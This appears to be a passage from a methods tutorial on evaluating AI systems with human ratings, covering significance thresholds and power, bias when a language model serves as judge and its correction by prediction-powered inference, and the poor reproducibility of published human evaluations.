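The same document contains 33 guidelines for randomised trials that measure how access to AI affects what people can do. The guidelines include preregistration, a single primary outcome, identical interfaces for all groups, and blinded graders. Although these trials differ from studies in which people rate texts, most of the advice applies to both. According to the document, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

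The strictest guideline is an alpha of 0.005 for novel causal claims, relaxed for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. Under this guideline, researchers should also describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of significant or not. The redesigned study's p-value of 0.012 is below its own threshold of 0.05 but above the stricter one.

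Lowering alpha from 0.05 to 0.005 requires about 70 percent more people for the same power. In the original study, with 30 people per group and one rating each, the power to detect a difference of 0.8 points would drop from about 60 to 25 percent. The guidelines advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which in that design would require 170 to 300 people per group at 0.005. With 80 people instead of 60, the redesigned study would have 80 percent power to detect a difference of half a point at 0.005.

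The stricter threshold protects well against chance but hardly at all against rival explanations. In the earlier calculation, the mechanism had a probability of 0.30. With 80 percent power, and chance as the only alternative, a significant result raises that probability to 0.87 at an alpha of 0.05 and to 0.99 at 0.005. If a rival cause is present in half of the other cases, the result raises it only to 0.45 and 0.46. A team with money for 70 percent more raters may learn more by spending it on a better control condition.

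For a small study, a good alternative is to use a threshold of 0.05, describe the result as suggestive and repeat the study with new people and new messages. If restating had no effect, both studies would be significant in the predicted direction once in 1,600 attempts, compared with once in 400 for a single study at 0.005. If the true difference were half a point, two studies with sixty people each would both succeed about 84 percent of the time. The team pays for the second study only if the first succeeds, and can add the inaccurate restatement to it.

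### Using a language model as a judge

Many researchers now use a language model instead of people to score responses. They commonly have the model score every response and people score a small sample, report that the two sets of scores agree well, and run significance tests on the model's scores. Arawjo shows that this can produce many false positives, often more when agreement is high.

Suppose people give replies that restate and other replies of the same length equal ratings on average, but the judge gives the restating replies 0.2 points more. The judge scores 1,000 replies of each type in each study. If it otherwise follows human ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.94, a test on its scores will find a significant difference in about 85 percent of studies. For a much noisier judge with the same bias but a correlation of only 0.71, the figure is 62 percent, because the noise makes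 the bias harder to detect.

A high correlation does not rule out such a bias, because 0.2 points is tiny compared with the differences between good and bad replies. In Arawjo's simulations with Likert-type scores, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on most measures, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". The false positive rate returned to the intended 5 percent only when agreement was above 0.99.

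Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human scores to correct the judge. Suppose the judge scores 300 replies of each type and people score a random 30 of each. On those 30, people rate the restating replies 0.45 points higher and the judge rates them 0.70 points higher. On all 300, the judge's difference is 0.60. The corrected difference is

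0.45 + w × (0.60 − 0.70)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method estimates from the data. If the judge always adds 0.2 points to restating replies, both numbers in brackets contain the extra 0.2 and it cancels out. What remains is useful information. The random sample happened to include replies that favoured restating a little more than usual, so the human difference of 0.45 is probably slightly too high. If the judge is good, w is close to 1 and the estimate moves down towards 0.35. If the judge is useless, w is close to 0 and the human result stands. The standard error also reflects the fact that the correction comes from only 30 replies of each type.

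The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. With n human labels among N replies, the study is about as informative as one with this many human labels:

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

With 30 human labels, 300 replies and a ρ² of 0.4, the effective sample size is 47. Unlimited replies would raise it only to 50. Arawjo considers a judge worth using if ρ² is at least about 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Researchers should aim for at least 30 human labels per condition and never use fewer than 15. They must choose the items to label at random, and must not use those items to improve the judge's prompt.

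Arawjo demonstrates the problem with 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored all the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models also scored the essays, and their average scores agreed well with the human scores on a sample of 30 essays per topic (weighted kappa of 0.66). A test on the models' scores gave p = 0.0002, because the models rated one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low. After correction, p was 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random samples, the result was significant 5 percent of the time.

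A judge could replace some of the invented team's messages but not its raters. Suppose differences between replies account for a fifth of the variance in single ratings, and raters and chance account for the rest. Even a perfect judge would then reach a ρ² of only 0.2 with single ratings, though it could reach 0.6 with the average of six raters. The team would also need a version of the method for mixed models, which Arawjo leaves to future work.

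The method gives no benefit when a language model plays a user and fills in the questionnaire, unless the model has information about each real participant. Without that information, it would predict the same answer for everyone who saw the same reply, so its predictions could not account for differences between those people.

### When other teams repeat the ratings

Few researchers check whether a published rating study gives the same result when repeated. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) write that language researchers "virtually never" question the reproducibility of human evaluations. They estimate that others could repeat only about 5 percent of these evaluations from the published information, and about 20 percent with the original researchers' help. Teams that tried to repeat such studies have found faulty rating forms,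 unjustified exclusions of raters and errors in the reported results.

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight attempts to repeat parts of six studies, with detailed information from the original researchers. The table shows how many pairs of systems came out in the same order as in the original studies.

| What people judged | Evaluators in the repetition | Pairs in the same order |
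|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning (two attempts) | 120 each | 6 of 6 both times |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Overall quality of summaries (two attempts) | 4 each | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept the meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Factual errors in definitions | 2 | 1 of 3 |

In the study of definitions, the original evaluators agreed that 16, 33 and 67 percent of the three systems' definitions contained errors. In the repetition, the figures were 57, 51 and 54 percent, so the large difference between systems almost disappeared. In the study of rewritten sentences, the system that originally scored highest scored lowest in the repetition.

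In the readability study, new evaluators ranked the systems in the same order but scored each one between 0.6 and 0.9 points lower on a 5-point scale. This is a good reason not to compare a new chatbot's average rating with one from another team's paper. A team comparing two systems should have the same people rate both.

Across 26 sets of evaluations from 2023 to 2025, scores tended to vary less between repetitions when there were more evaluators, when people compared systems directly instead of scoring them one at a time, and when there were few possible answers. The two least reproducible evaluations both asked people to count things, such as redundant statements. These patterns are only suggestive, because the studies differed in many ways. Three of the more reproducible results came from a study with only three evaluators.

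Sometimes a study's results cannot be reproduced and the reason is unclear. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce an evaluation of the fluency of computer-generated text. They had limited information about the original study, recruited from a different pool of participants and had no access to individual responses, so they could not trace the disagreement to particular raters or texts.

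The invented team can spare others this problem by publishing its 40 messages, all 120 replies, the instructions, the items and each individual rating with an anonymous code for the rater. It should also publish its analysis code, because readers need it to find coding errors. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, about a quarter of articles in fields that require researchers to share data and code contain non-trivial coding errors.
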